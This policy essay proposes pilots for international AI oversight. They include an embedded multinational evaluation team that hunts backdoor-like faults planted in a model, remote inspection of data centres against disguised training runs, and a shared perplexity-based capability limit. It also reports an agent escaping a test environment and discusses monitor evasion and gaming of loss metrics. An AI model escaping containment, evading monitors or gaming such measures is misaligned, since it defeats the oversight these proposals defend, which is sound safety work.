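The programme would succeed if at least one regulator changed a test, a piece of guidance or a condition on a company because of a result. It would have failed if one government were paying for nearly everything, or if company funders steered grants away from awkward questions. If it produced good papers but no regulator had used them after a year, that would be disappointing but not proof of failure, since useful research often takes longer.

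### A multinational team inside a company

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams, which is much more than outsiders usually get. However, the organisations could all come from one country.

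A pilot could make the team international. Eight researchers from four national institutes would spend 20 working days at a company, studying an unreleased model on the company's computers without taking a copy. Four could only question the model and read its answers, while the other four could also examine its inner workings.

The company could compare the two groups by preparing a second model with a hidden fault, such as writing insecure code whenever a particular customer's name appears. Only a few employees would know the fault. If the group with deeper access found it and the other group didn't, regulators would have a good reason to require deeper access by law. A single planted fault could mislead regulators, so the company should prepare five or six faults of different kinds.

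Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead part of the work and have the right to publish. Otherwise, the institute with the most staff would probably run everything again. The company could remove trade secrets from the report, but not bad results, and a neutral referee would decide disputes.

The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both signed in Paris, and either could host the team without American permission. Their models are less capable than the best ones, so a visit would test the working arrangements better than it would test the most dangerous abilities. A later visit to OpenAI or Anthropic would matter more, and would also show whether the US government would let foreign experts study an unreleased American model.

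The visit would succeed if the team finished and published its work and found something the company's own staff had missed, and if no secrets leaked. If the company or its government refused the visit, the pilot would fail, but it would show that a joint research centre needs a legal right of access before it is built.

### A trial of remote data-centre checks

Belfield would leave trial inspections of data centres until a late phase, but a small trial on a public supercomputer could start earlier. For example, Britain could lend 256 of the GPUs in its Isambard-AI machine to inspectors from another country. The inspectors would try to tell remotely whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, without seeing any of the software.

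The inspectors would try to detect training from the chips' electricity use and the pattern of data moving between them. Chips that train one large model together constantly exchange a great deal of data, whereas small groups of chips can answer questions separately. A team of engineers would try to disguise training as ordinary use. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, would probably be hardest to detect, because much of it consists of generating answers, as ordinary use does.

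The trial would have to measure false alarms as well as missed violations. Suppose one in every 100 sessions at real data centres hides forbidden training, and inspectors catch 90% of those but raise a false alarm in 5% of honest sessions. In 1,000 sessions they would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and governments would soon stop believing the alarms. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, there would be only about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 correct ones, and inspectors could follow up each one.

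The inspectors would need about 300 honest sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Another 100 sessions would contain hidden training. If each session lasted an hour, the trial would use about 102,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000–300,000 at $2–3 an hour. Staff and sensors would cost more, but the trial would still be cheap compared with most proposals for a joint project.

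The trial would succeed if the sensors caught at least 90 of the 100 hidden runs with no false alarms. It would fail if the engineers found an easy way to disguise a run, or if the sensors revealed private data. National regulators would learn whether they could independently check a company's reports of its computing power. An international agency would learn whether a country could accept monitoring without exposing its models.

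A good result on 256 chips would justify a second trial at a commercial data centre, where the owner has a real interest in keeping the inspectors out. It wouldn't show whether the method works on 100,000 chips.

### A shared measure of capability

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a possible sixth pilot. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs compare their models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's figures. Each lab would commit not to cross shared limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

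In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

Altman and Brockman took the idea further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where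 the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises them:

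- *It misses later training.* OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and was less capable, with 137 points to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- *It is easy to cheat.* A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
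- *It would change how companies train.* They would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments worry about but harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

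Larsen, Lifland and Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that Pachocki had already acknowledged that later training was a gap. They think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, and would include it as part of a larger set of rules. This seems about right. Loss is a precise number that a company finds hard to dispute, and a useful early sign of what a model may be able to do after further training.

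Perplexity is hard to compare across labs because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The second model predicts the passage slightly better, with a total loss of 480 compared with 500 for the first, even though its perplexity is higher, at about 11 compared with 7.4.

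A pilot could solve this by measuring models' loss per character on one secret set of new texts. AISI or another institute would hold the texts, and OpenAI and Anthropic would run five or six of their older models on them under supervision. The institute would then compare the results with the models' scores on tests of hacking, research ability and evading monitors. If models with lower loss reliably scored higher, regulators could use loss to decide which models to examine closely. If loss often ranked models incorrectly, as it did with GPT-4.5 and o3, regulators should treat it as background information.

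The companies could start this without any government's approval and with little antitrust risk, but it would reveal commercial information. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

### Which pilots would reveal the most

A pilot best tests whether the two efforts can run together if it requires a national authority and an international team to rely on each other, and if it could plausibly either succeed or fail within a year. The table ranks the six pilots by these two criteria.

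| Rank | Pilot | What it would reveal | Can it begin without Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared test | Whether regulators will act on joint science | Yes |
| 2 | Multinational team | Whether a joint project can get inside a lab | Yes, at a company outside the US |
| 3 | Incident channel | Whether regulators will share what they learn | Yes, with California as a partial substitute |
| 4 | Joint research | Whether science can answer regulators' questions | Yes |
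| 5 | Data-centre checks | Whether an international agency could detect violations | Yes, on a public supercomputer |
| 6 | Capability measure | Whether one number can tell regulators where to look | Yes, if the companies agree |

The shared test comes first because supporters of running both efforts assume that regulators will use a joint project's work, and this pilot would require two regulators to use it or explain why they didn't. The multinational team is a close second because it would directly test the main worry about a research centre, which is that companies or their governments will shut it out.

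The incident channel would be the easiest to start and might prevent harm, so governments should set it up early even though it ranks third. Joint research ranks lower mainly because one year is too short to judge it fairly. The data-centre trial could be very valuable to a future agency but would provide little evidence of how well existing regulators and a research project would work together. The capability measure is last because it depends more on rival companies than on governments.

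All six steps can begin without the Chinese government's permission. Testers can download Chinese open models for the shared test, and the data-centre trial needs only a willing host. If that trial worked, China's participation would become essential, because monitoring only one side's data centres would not reassure anyone. Singapore might be a better host than Britain for a second round that Chinese engineers could attend.

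American participation would matter sooner. Without it, the incident channel would lack reports that only federal agencies receive, and the multinational team might never see the most capable models. But the other governments can start before this is settled. The EU can use its own law to examine an American model sold in Europe, and American companies have already agreed in Paris to more cooperation than their government has.
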